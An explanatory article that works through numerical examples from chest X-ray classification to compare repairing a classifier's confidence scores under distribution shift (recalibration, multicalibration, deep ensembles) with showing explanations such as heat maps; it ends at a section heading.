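# Repairing an AI Model's Confidence or Showing Explanations When the Data Change

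## What goes wrong with a model's confidence when the data change

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as e-mails into spam or not spam, or chest X-rays into pneumonia or no pneumonia. Most classifiers also give each answer a probability, called a confidence score, which people use to judge how much to trust the answer. Developers usually check these scores on the same kind of data the model was trained on. When the model is used elsewhere, its accuracy often drops while its confidence stays the same. Some researchers want to repair the confidence score, while others want to show people an explanation of each answer so that they can spot the mistakes themselves.

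Suppose an X-ray classifier looks for pneumonia. At the hospital where its developers trained it, about 90 of every 100 answers given with 90% confidence were right. A second hospital with different scanners installs the same program. It still reports 90% confidence for image after image, but now only 60 of every 100 such answers are right. The radiologist cannot tell this from the screen. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, call such errors silent because a wrong output looks no less confident than a correct one.

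Real classifiers behave in much the same way. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two standard image networks on CheXpert, a collection of X-rays from Stanford, and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital system. The tests covered two conditions, pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and pleural effusion (fluid in the same place). When the networks were wrong at the new site, their average confidence was between 0.70 and 0.83.

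### Three ways in which data change

A model's source data are the data developers use to train and tune it, and its target data are the data it processes afterwards. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift. X stands for the input (the image) and Y for the correct answer (pneumonia or not).

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and correct answer does not. In symbols, P(X) differs between source and target while P(Y|X), the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same. In the invented case, for example, the new scanners produce grainier images, but each answer is as likely for a given image as it was before. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) names differences in scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations as the common causes in medicine.

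In a label shift, the frequency of the answers changes, but each condition still looks the same. For example, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

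A gap that large greatly affects how confident a model should be. Suppose only the frequency of pneumonia differed. At Mount Sinai, the odds of pneumonia before anyone looks at an image are 0.342 to 0.658, or about 0.52. If the correct probability for an image there is 90%, which is odds of 9, then the evidence in the image must multiply the odds by about 17. At the NIH, the starting odds are about 0.012, so the same evidence gives odds of about 0.21, or a probability of 17%. A model that still reported 90% would be far too confident, even if it had not misread the image.

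Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and correct answer. For example, one hospital may count any suspicious shadow as pneumonia while another waits for a laboratory test, so the same image can have two different correct answers. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) lists annotation policy and the annotators' experience among the sources of this shift. It may also be present in the CheXpert experiment, because Zhang and colleagues counted findings marked "uncertain" as positive in training but left them out of the MIMIC-CXR test. Part of the gap they measured could therefore come from the labelling rather than the images.

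In hospital data, these kinds of shift can occur together. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, classify the move from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR as a change of scanner, disease frequency and population at once. It is also hard to tell from a model's outputs which kind of shift has happened, because new image characteristics and a new disease frequency can alter the outputs in similar ways (*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, 2024). This matters because a correction for one kind of shift can fail on another.

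### Measuring the gap

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence agrees with its actual accuracy: of the answers given at 70%, 70% are right, and the same holds at every other level. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the cases into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the cases:

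ECE = Σ (cases in group ÷ all cases) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here is the calculation for 100 images at the invented second hospital.

| Confidence | Images | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.150 |
| 70% | 25 | 14 | 56% | 0.14 | 0.035 |
| 60% | 25 | 13 | 52% | 0.08 | 0.020 |

The last column sums to an ECE of 0.205, so the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. In the CheXpert experiment, ECE at the new site ranged from 0.022 to 0.181, depending on the network and the condition.

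The low end of that range may be misleading. It comes from a network that detects pneumothorax and had an average confidence of 0.83 on its wrong answers. Pneumothorax is rare and the network was right on most images, so its few confident mistakes probably had little effect on the average. ECE also ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy, so an underconfident model and an overconfident one can have the same ECE. Roschewitz and colleagues add that ECE depends on how the predictions are grouped and becomes unreliable on small test sets.

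The Brier score, which needs no groups, is the average squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, it depends only on the model's confidence in its answer and whether that answer is right. An answer at 90% confidence scores 0.1² = 0.01 if it is right and 0.9² = 0.81 if it is wrong. In the first row of the table, 60% of the answers are right, so the average is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. If the model had given 60% confidence instead, its score would have been 0.24. On these images, the inflated confidence scores worse than an uninformative 50% on every answer, which would score 0.25.

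### Why the confidence breaks when the relation holds

Covariate shift poses a puzzle. If every image still means what it meant before, why should the confidence go wrong?

A perfect predictor would stay calibrated when the mix of images changes, because it gives each image its true probability. Every image it rates at 90% has a true probability of 90%, so 90% of those answers are right whatever selection of images a new hospital sees.

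Real models give the same confidence score to images on which their accuracy differs. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to both sharp images, on which it is right 96% of the time, and grainy images, on which it is right 56% of the time. At the first hospital, 85% of these images are sharp and 15% are grainy, so the model's accuracy on them is 0.85 × 0.96 + 0.15 × 0.56 = 0.90, and it is perfectly calibrated at this confidence level. At the second hospital, which has older scanners, 10% are sharp and 90% are grainy, so the accuracy falls to 0.10 × 0.96 + 0.90 × 0.56 = 0.60. The model and the meaning of each image are unchanged, but the model's underconfidence on sharp images no longer cancels its overconfidence on grainy ones.

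The grainy images got too high a score because training adjusts a model to reduce its average error over the source data, and a kind of image that is rare there contributes very little to the average. The model's scores for such images are mostly extrapolated from the common ones. Covariate shift can also make scores too low, although overconfidence is more dangerous for the radiologist. In a small artificial example from *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, Pampari and Ermon (2020) fitted a network to a limited sample of source points and then calibrated it on source data. Among source points with scores between 0.7 and 0.8, between 70% and 80% were positive, as they should be. Among target points with scores in the same range, nearly all were positive, so the scores were too low.

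Covariate shift does not always break calibration. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, proved that a score keeps its meaning under covariate shift exactly when the inputs that receive it have the same average true probability in the source and target data. In the hospital example, that average fell from 90% to 60%. In the paper's example, the source inputs lie mostly on one side of zero and the target inputs mostly on the other, but calibration does not change because the score and the true probability are both symmetric around zero. A model can meet this condition and still be badly calibrated. In the same example, inputs scored at 0.75 have a true probability of 0.5 both before and after the shift.

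In practice, nobody at the second hospital can check the condition directly. It involves true probabilities, which one can only estimate from models fitted to the source data.

### Calibration is not discrimination

If someone at the second hospital replaced the scores in the table with the observed accuracies (60% for the first group, 56% for the second and 52% for the third), the ECE on these images would fall to zero. The radiologist would then know that the model is right a little more than half of the time, but would have almost no idea which answers to check.

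Calibration doesn't measure discrimination, which is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. Compare two models that are each right on 60 of 100 images. The first gives every answer 60% confidence. The second gives 100% to 20 answers, all of them right, and 50% to the other 80, of which 40 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. With the second model, a radiologist can leave 20 images alone and spend the time on the other 80, whereas the first gives no reason to look at one image before another. The Brier score rewards discrimination as well as calibration, so it registers some of this difference (0.24 for the first model and 0.20 for the second, where lower is better).

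Medical studies often report a related quantity, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the CheXpert experiment, AUC fell by about 7 to 13 points at the new site. Chapagai and colleagues trained on X-rays from the NIH and tested on X-rays from Stanford, and the average AUC of one network fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. But the level of the scores had shifted, so with the decision threshold chosen at the NIH, the share of patients with edema (fluid in the lungs) whom the network flagged dropped from 42% to under 1%, although it still ranked these patients reasonably well.

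A failure like the one with edema is easier to repair because the ranking of patients is intact and only the scores need changing. If the ranking itself has worsened, mapping the scores to new values will not restore it. Ranking patients by disease also differs from ranking answers by whether they are right. When Chapagai and colleagues calculated the AUC for the second task, using the findings their networks had flagged, the networks' confidence reached only about 0.61 to 0.69, and it was no better than 0.66 at the hospital where the networks were trained.

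### What explanations are meant to do

An explanation is information shown with an answer about how the model reached it, such as highlighted parts of the input, similar examples or a written rationale. Chest X-ray classifiers usually come with a heat map laid over the image. The map is a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the answer. It is meant to help the radiologist notice when the wrong part of the image influenced the answer. For example, a pneumothorax classifier may have learned to respond to the chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition, and a bright spot on the tube should alert the radiologist to this. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) treats chest drains and the type of X-ray machine as shortcuts of this kind.

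The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, distinguish this from raising people's trust in general, which does harm when the model is poor. They suggest that a confidence score can show people directly when to use their own judgment. An explanation might do this indirectly, since in an uncertain case no single feature may stand out, which could serve as a warning.

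It is less clear whether a heat map can give such a warning for a single image. Zhang, Lam and colleagues examined heat maps from one of their networks for images where its confidence in a pneumothorax was at least 90%. In 15 of 18 correct answers the map centred on the upper right lung, which they attribute to the way many of the Stanford patients had developed the condition. All 8 false alarms showed the same pattern. Someone who studied the maps together could discover the network's focus on this region and distrust it at the new hospital, but a radiologist with only one map could not have told a true alarm from a false one. The numbers are small, and Zhang, Lam and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

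The alternative to showing explanations is to repair the confidence score or change how the model uses it. There are four main ways to do this. A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks, which tend to disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Recalibration adjusts the scores of a finished model, usually with a small set of labelled cases. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, built to contain the right answer at a chosen rate. Abstention lets the model withhold its answer when its confidence is below a threshold.

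Do these repairs close the gap between confidence and accuracy when the data change? If they did, and the screen at the second hospital showed 60% confidence, matching the model's accuracy, would an explanation still help the radiologist find the 40 wrong answers in every 100?

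## What an explanation can add to a calibrated score, in decision theory

Whether an explanation would still help the radiologist once the score is repaired depends on which decisions it could improve. Decision theory lets us work this out before running an experiment, by calculating how much better a decision-maker could do with a piece of information than without it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use this idea to prove that an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from explanations. But the same proof implies that an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from the confidence score either, so the interesting question is how real users differ from the ideal one.

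### How to put a value on information

A decision problem in this framework has four parts. The state is the unknown fact that matters, such as whether a patient has a disease. The actions are the available choices, such as performing a biopsy or not. The utility function assigns points to each combination of action and state, and the prior is the probability of each state before the decision-maker sees any evidence. A signal is whatever the decision-maker then sees, such as the X-ray, the model's answer, a heat map or all of them together.

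In the paper's medical example, a biopsy earns 1 point if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Leaving the patient alone earns a fixed amount in between, set at 0.5 for illustration. Suppose 30% of patients have the disease. Without any signal, a biopsy for everyone earns 0.30 points per patient and a biopsy for no one earns 0.50, so the best possible result is 0.50. Suppose a test then singles out a fifth of the patients, of whom 90% have the disease, compared with 15% of the rest. A doctor who performs biopsies only on the first group earns 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58 points per patient, so the test is worth 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08 points per patient.

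In general, a rational agent, decision theory's term for an ideal decision-maker, receives a signal V, uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability of each state, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. R(V) is the average utility this agent earns, and R(∅) is the average it earns from the prior alone. The value of the signal is R(V) − R(∅). Nobody with only this signal can earn more than R(V) on average.

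Guo, Ustun and Hullman estimated this value for heart disease in a hospital collection of chest X-rays. They first grouped similar images, because every image is unique and an agent fitted to single images would memorise the answers. The images were worth about 0.12 points per patient, roughly a quarter of the score an agent gets from the prior alone. Had the value been close to zero, there would have been little reason to explain anything, because even a perfect reading of the images would hardly have improved the decisions.

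### Why an ideal decision-maker gains nothing

Let X be everything known about the case, Ŷ the model's prediction and Z the explanation. Proposition 1 of the paper is that

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

An agent who already has the case and the prediction earns exactly as much without the explanation as with it.

An explanation method is a function that produces a heat map from the image and the prediction, so anyone who has both could compute the map. For a given image and prediction, the map is the same whether or not the patient has the disease. Evidence that is the same in either case cannot change the agent's probabilities, so the best action stays the same.

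The formal proof uses a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the 1950s. A garbling of a signal is anything one can produce from it without learning more about the state, such as a blurred copy, a summary or the result of a calculation. Blackwell proved that a garbling is never worth more than the original, whatever the decision problem. Here, each side of the equation is a garbling of the other, because one can compute the map from the image and the prediction, and one can discard the map to get back to the image and the prediction alone. The two sides are therefore worth the same.

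The theorem gives no reason to prefer scores to explanations, because the same reasoning applies to scores. Corollary 1 of the paper shows that if the agent has every input the model uses, then R(X, Ŷ) = R(X), because the prediction is calculated from the image. A confidence score is also calculated from the image, whether it comes from one network or the average of several. Recalibration does use labelled cases from outside the image, but the ideal agent already knows anything those cases could teach.

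Guo, Ustun and Hullman conclude that anyone who offers people an explanation assumes those people are not ideal decision-makers. The same is true of anyone who offers them a confidence score, unless the model has inputs that the people lack.

### What the ideal agent knows and the radiologist does not

The ideal agent knows the joint distribution, which is how often each combination of image, prediction, explanation and state occurs. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that to do the same, a person would need to know how reliable the AI is, how good their own judgment is, when the two tend to agree, and which is more likely to be right in which circumstances. They add that in most real settings people are far from knowing all this. After a distribution shift, the radiologist is even further from it, because their experience with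 the model at the first hospital came from a different mix of patients.

Covariate shift would not harm the ideal agent, just as it leaves a perfect predictor calibrated. It harms only people who rely on a summary of the image, such as a score that used to mean a 90% probability and now means 60%, and Proposition 1 does not cover these people.

A heat map can give a radiologist information that the score does not. Suppose a radiologist finds an image hard to read and is inclined to go with the model, which reports a pneumothorax. The radiologist does not know whether the model based its answer on the edge of the lung or on a chest drain, and a bright spot on the drain shows that it was the drain. The map adds no fact about the patient that was missing from the image, but it shows how the model reached its answer, and therefore how much to trust the answer for this patient. The map would not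 help someone who could read the image perfectly or who knew exactly how the model worked.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe several kinds of imperfect user. A misinformed agent sees the case only imprecisely, and an explanation may make the missing information easier to get. A misoptimizing agent has the right beliefs but chooses erratically. Such an agent could decide whether to accept the prediction by checking whether the highlighted features agree with their own understanding of the task.

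An uninformed agent knows nothing about how cases, predictions and outcomes are related, and so has no basis for judging either the prediction or the explanation. An explanation helps this agent only if it contains direct information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is right, which is a confidence score. So in theory, a completely uninformed user is better off with the score. The radiologist at the second hospital knows little about how the model behaves with the new scanners but a lot about chests, so a heat map can help only through that medical knowledge.

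They also reanalysed two earlier experiments to see where explanations could help. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Unaided, they captured only about a fifth of the value available in the text, and highlighted words or similar examples raised their accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. The explanations contained almost nothing that people weren't already using, and they changed accuracy by at most 2 points in either direction. These results fit the theory, but highlighting random words in the hotel reviews also raised accuracy by 7 points, so part of the gain probably came from something other than the information in the highlights.

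### Three gaps between the screen and the best decision

To see how much each kind of help could be worth, suppose the model at the second hospital shows 90% confidence on every image but is right on only 60% of them, while the radiologist alone is right on 75%.

A radiologist who believes the model's 90% score follows the model every time, since her own accuracy is 75%, and ends up with 60% accuracy. If the hospital recalibrates the score, the screen shows 60% for every image, so she does better to ignore the model and is right on 75%. The recalibrated score raises accuracy by 15 points even though it is the same for every patient. Guo, Ustun and Hullman similarly observe that a fixed statement of a model's overall accuracy can be more useful than a signal with more information about each case, if it leads people to rely on their own knowledge.

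The 60% may be an average of very different cases. Suppose the model is right on 90% of the images in one half and on 30% in the other. If something shows the radiologist which half an image belongs to, the radiologist can follow the model in the strong half and decide alone in the weak half, and will be right on 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 75% = 82.5% of the images. Reversing the model's answers in the weak half would be worse than deciding alone, because on a yes-or-no question the reversed answers would be right 70% of the time.

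The arithmetic is the same whether the halves are separated by a finer score, high in one half and low in the other, or by a heat map that lies on the edge of the lung in the strong half and on the chest drain in the weak half. The two differ in who has to supply the knowledge. The finer score requires developers to have a method that detects which images the model handles badly, and the radiologist only has to read a number. The heat map requires the radiologist to look at it, recognise the drain and conclude that the answer is unreliable. A radiologist who does all this reaches 82.5% even if the screen still shows 90% for every image, but one who finds every map reassuring gains nothing.

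Finally, the radiologist may know something that is not in the image. Suppose the patient's history reveals half of the model's mistakes in the strong half, and the radiologist overrules the model in exactly these cases. Accuracy then rises from 90% to 95% in the strong half and to 85% overall.

| What the radiologist has | What the radiologist does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 90% on every image | Follows the model | 60% |
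| A score of 60% on every image | Decides alone | 75% |
| A signal that separates strong cases from weak ones | Follows the model on the strong cases only | 82.5% |
| The same signal and the patient's history | Also overrules the model where the history gives the answer | 85% |

In the table, the rise from 60% to 75% comes from correcting the level of confidence, the rise to 82.5% from better discrimination, and the rise to 85% from knowledge that only the person has.

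Recalibration corrects the level of the score, but it can't improve discrimination in this example, because all the images start with the same score. A score computed from the image also doesn't include the patient's history. In Blackwell's terms, a recalibrated score is a garbling of the original, so it helps people at this hospital only because they don't already know that "90%" means 60% there.

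The sizes of the gaps depend on the person as well as the model. If the radiologist alone were right on only 55% of the images, recalibration would gain nothing, because the radiologist would still do better to follow the model, which is right on 60%. Separating the halves would then matter much more, because following the model in the strong half and reversing it in the weak half would raise accuracy from 60% to 80%.

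### When a calibrated score conflicts with the person's judgment

The third gap, in private knowledge, can remain even when the score is perfectly calibrated. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that a sensible doctor who would treat a patient at a certain level of confidence would also treat the patient if either the model or the doctor were more confident. They prove that in infinitely many situations, nobody who follows this principle can make the best decisions, even with perfectly calibrated scores.

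In a small example, the model gives half of the patients a 40% chance of disease and the other half 60%. Within each half, the radiologist suspects disease in half of the patients and doubts it in the others. The table shows how many patients in each of the four groups have the disease.

| | Model's score 40% | Model's score 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist doubts disease | 10% | 80% |
| Radiologist suspects disease | 70% | 40% |

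The scores are calibrated, because the first column averages 40% and the second 60%. The radiologist's judgment is also sound on average, since 55% of the suspected patients have the disease, compared with 45% of the others. But among the suspected patients, those with the higher score are less likely to have the disease. This could happen if the patients in the bottom right have an old scar that misleads both the radiologist and the model, while those in the bottom left have a suspicious history that the model never receives.

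The best policy treats the groups with 80% and 70% and makes the right decision for 75% of the patients. To follow it, a radiologist who suspects disease would have to treat at a score of 40% and hold back at 60%, which no sensible person would do. The best policy that never counts higher confidence against treatment treats everyone except the patients in the top left, and it is right for 70%.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that this can happen even if the score is the true probability of disease given everything the model receives. So even fully repairing the score would not always be enough, because the person has other evidence that the score doesn't reflect.

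Their solution is to require the score to be aligned with the person's confidence, meaning that the true probability of disease never falls when either one rises. If the score is perfectly aligned, some sensible policy is also the best one. If it violates alignment by at most α, the loss is limited. With 1 point for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, their bound is 2.5 × α, so an α of 0.02 lowers accuracy by at most 5 percentage points.

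One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the score separately for each level of the person's own confidence. In the example, the screen would show a doubting radiologist 10% or 80% and a suspecting radiologist 70% or 40%. Treating everyone above 50% then gives the right decision for 75% of the patients, and the radiologist never has to act against a score. The program must ask for the radiologist's opinion before it shows the score, and the hospital needs enough labelled cases at each level of confidence. If its data shift, the hospital would have to collect these cases again.

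The evidence from people is encouraging but thin. The 2023 paper analysed 15,063 existing predictions by 471 American participants who had used a classifier on four tasks. People's confidence rose with the classifier's, as the theory assumes. People with the classifier outperformed the classifier alone only in recognising cities from photographs, where the scores were almost perfectly aligned. In dating paintings, for example, the classifier alone had an AUC of 0.867, while people using it reached 0.820. But the comparison covers only four tasks, which differ in many other ways, and the paper advises treating it with caution.

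Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) then ran an experiment with 703 people, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. After seeing a perfectly calibrated AI's confidence, they could change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards people saw. When the first guess was poor, participants in the high-alignment groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end up with the best guess than those in the lowest-alignment group.

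That difference overstates what a hospital could gain by adjusting a score, because the groups' own evidence also differed. A fairer test is the group for which the researchers left the cards unchanged and multicalibrated the AI's confidence. The largest violation of alignment fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and people chose the best guess about 2 percentage points more often. This small gain was uncertain for people whose first guess was poor.

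Alignment may also make it easier to learn how to use a score. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a user who does not know the joint distribution and learns from seeing the right answer after each case. Regret is the total utility the learner loses compared with someone who used the best policy from the start. Without alignment, the learner may have to find out what to do for every combination of their own confidence and the AI's. In the worst case, regret then grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T), where H and B are the numbers of confidence levels of the person and the AI, and T is the number of decisions. With perfect alignment, the learner needs only one cut-off for each level of their own confidence, and the paper gives a procedure whose regret grows no faster than √(H × T × log T).

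Going from 1 AI confidence level to 100 multiplies the first formula by ten but does not change the second. Both formulas are mathematical limits for an ideal learning procedure, so they do not predict how fast a radiologist would learn. The hospital may also not find out the right answer for every image, which would limit the radiologist's feedback. When the data change, the radiologist may have to learn the cut-offs again.

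### Pointing out what the person has missed

Multicalibration changes the score to suit the person. An explanation could instead direct the person to the part of the model's evidence that they haven't used. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure how much such evidence there is. Any information that people use should affect their decisions, so the method treats a person's past decisions as a signal and calculates how well a rational agent would do with it. It then gives the agent the model's predictions as well. The agent's improvement measures the value of the information in the predictions that the person was not using.

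They tested this on chest X-rays by comparing five image models with radiologists' written reports, using blood tests for heart problems as the correct answer. Each model added information to the reports, and vice versa. This suggests that the gap in private knowledge exists in radiology, although we can't tell from the calculation whether the radiologists knew something that was not in the image or read the image differently.

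People don't necessarily use such information when they have it. In an earlier experiment on detecting faked videos, an AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the information available, and people's own judgments contained about 15%. When people could see the AI's predictions, their decisions contained only about 30%, so they would have done better by copying the AI.

To draw attention to the unused information, Guo, Wu and colleagues modified SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method. SHAP adds the features of a case one at a time, measures how much each one changes the expected prediction, and averages the result over the possible orders. Their version, ILIV-SHAP, measures how much each feature contributes to the benefit of having the prediction in addition to the person's own decision. A feature that strongly affects the prediction gets a low value if people already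 take it into account.

In one experiment, 421 Americans estimated the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI. They saw six features of each house, but the researchers had labeled two of them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled their values so that people could make little use of them. One AI used all six features and the other used only the four understandable ones. The two AIs were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%.

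With the AI that used all six features, predictions without an explanation reduced people's average error by 5.96 percentage points. Adding ordinary SHAP values barely changed this (5.88 points). When the screen also highlighted the features ILIV-SHAP picked out, the reduction was 6.94 points. With the other AI, which had less to add to people's own judgment, the reduction with highlights was 5.31 points, below that AI's average of 5.96 across all three displays. Highlighting may distract people when there is little for them to learn.

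The gain of about one point is real but small, and the researchers had built the hidden information into the task, as they acknowledge. The result also doesn't show that explanations work without good estimates of accuracy. To compute the highlights, Guo, Wu and colleagues used actual sale prices and guesses from earlier participants, so the highlights contain knowledge about when the AI improves on people's judgment. Ordinary SHAP values, which describe only the model, did not help. If the data shifted, someone would have to gather the prices and guesses again, much as for a recalibrated score. (Developers can also feed attributions into the confidence score itself, without showing them to anyone.)

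### Counting the same evidence twice

Private knowledge is most valuable when it is independent of what the model knows. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 people. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them is consulted and flags a patient, the probability that the patient has the disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, the probability is 83.1%.

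But if both flags came from the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second would add very little, and a doctor who took it as independent confirmation would be far too confident. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues modeled a person who makes it. The person and the AI each use a set of clues, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person estimates a quantity, and the loss is the squared error. Precision (one divided by the variance) measures how informative each source is.

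Suppose the prior and the person's own clues both have a precision of 1, and the AI is half as precise as the person's clues. Without the AI, the person's expected squared error is 0.50. With the AI's help, the error falls to 0.44 if the overlap is 25%, even though the person counts some clues twice. If the overlap is 75%, the error rises to 0.52, so the person would do better alone.

They prove that, for squared error and similar losses, the benefit of an AI always equals what an ideal user would gain from its information minus the loss from using that information badly. In the example with 75% overlap, an ideal user would gain 0.011, but double counting loses 0.031, for a net loss of 0.02. When the overlap λ is below one half, the AI always helps in this model. Above one half, it helps only if its precision exceeds (2λ − 1) times the combined precision of the prior and the person. In the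 example, the AI would have to be more precise than the person.

The model has not been tested on people, and the researchers leave measuring overlap in real fields to later work. It also covers only an AI's recommendations, not explanations. But it suggests a use for explanations, since a radiologist cannot tell from the AI's answer and a score calibrated over all patients how much of the evidence the two of them share. Amin and colleagues suggest designing interfaces that separate what is new in the AI's information from what the person already has. A heat map could do part of this. If it highlights only the shadow that the radiologist has already noticed, the AI's agreement should count for little, but if it highlights something else, the radiologist has a reason to look again.

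## Averaging several models: deep ensembles

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. Building one requires no images from the second hospital, so a manufacturer can do it before knowing where the program will run.

### How the averaging works

Developers take one network design and make M copies of it, often five. Each copy starts with different random weights (the numbers inside a network that training adjusts) and receives the training images in a different random order. Otherwise the copies, called members, train on the same data in the same way. When a new X-ray arrives, each member calculates a probability for every possible answer, and the ensemble reports the average:

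p̄ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M) ÷ M

Many settings of the weights fit the training images about equally well, and the random start affects which one each member reaches. The members tend to give similar answers on images like those in training, because the same data constrain them all, but they can disagree more on unfamiliar images.

Suppose the three networks in an ensemble give an image from the new scanners a 95%, 60% and 40% probability of pneumonia. The ensemble reports the average, 65%. With only the first network, the radiologist would have seen 95%. She can see from the lower number that the answer is doubtful, although there is no guarantee that 65% of such answers are right.

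The average does not show why the answer is doubtful. For that, researchers use entropy, which measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is: H(p) = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c, where the sum runs over the possible answers c. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 1 when each has half. The ensemble's entropy splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = average of the members' entropies + disagreement

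Disagreement is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the members' average entropy. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities and positive otherwise.

| Members' probabilities | Average | Total uncertainty | Members' average uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 60%, 40% | 65% | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| 65%, 65%, 65% | 65% | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 95%, 95%, 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

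The screen would show the same average, 65%, whether the members gave 95%, 60% and 40% or all gave 65%. If they all gave 65%, the image itself is usually considered ambiguous, perhaps because the shadow is faint. Disagreement suggests that the training data contained too few images of this kind to settle the answer.

Disagreement between an ensemble's members cannot reveal a mistake they all share. If most of the training patients with a pneumothorax already had a chest drain, every member could learn to rely on the drain, whatever its random start. All three members might then give a 95% probability of pneumothorax to a patient whose lung has healed but whose drain is still in place. The average would be 95% and the disagreement zero. Adding more members of the same kind would not change this, but a heat map could reveal the drain's influence.

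### The evidence that made ensembles popular

Developers had long used ensembles to raise accuracy. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed using them to estimate uncertainty. The main alternative was the Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single set. Exact calculations with such networks are infeasible, and the approximations are often slow and hard to set up. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reported that ensembles were at least as well calibrated as the approximate Bayesian methods, and that their uncertainty rose on inputs unlike the training data.

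They also tried training each member on a different random resample of the data, a standard way to make the members differ. This worsened the results, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples and networks do better with more data. Random starting weights and random ordering of the data made the members differ enough without resampling.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), from a team at Google and DeepMind, was the largest early test under shift. The team trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has a thousand categories. They then distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blur, each at five levels of intensity. They compared several methods, including a single network, the same network after temperature scaling (dividing its raw scores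 by one number fitted on undistorted data), and an ensemble of ten networks. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for the median distortion and for a severe one, at the 75th percentile.

| | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, severe | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
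| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On ImageNet, the ensemble removed about two thirds of the calibration error in both columns, while temperature scaling removed less than a third. The ensemble was also the most accurate method on the distorted images, but its error still grew with stronger distortion, as every method's did.

The advantage was smaller outside image classification. In a dataset of 37 million examples from online advertising, Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by replacing some feature values at random. The median ECE was 0.100 for the ensemble and 0.097 for the single network, although the ensemble had the better Brier score (0.366 against 0.385). In another test, the classifiers learned to recognise 10 kinds of bacteria from DNA and then received sequences from 60 other kinds as well. Ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65% of the answers they gave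 with at least 90% confidence were right. Any answer about an unknown kind of bacteria was wrong, but the ensemble's members often agreed on the same answer.

### Averaging lowers confidence, whether or not it is too high

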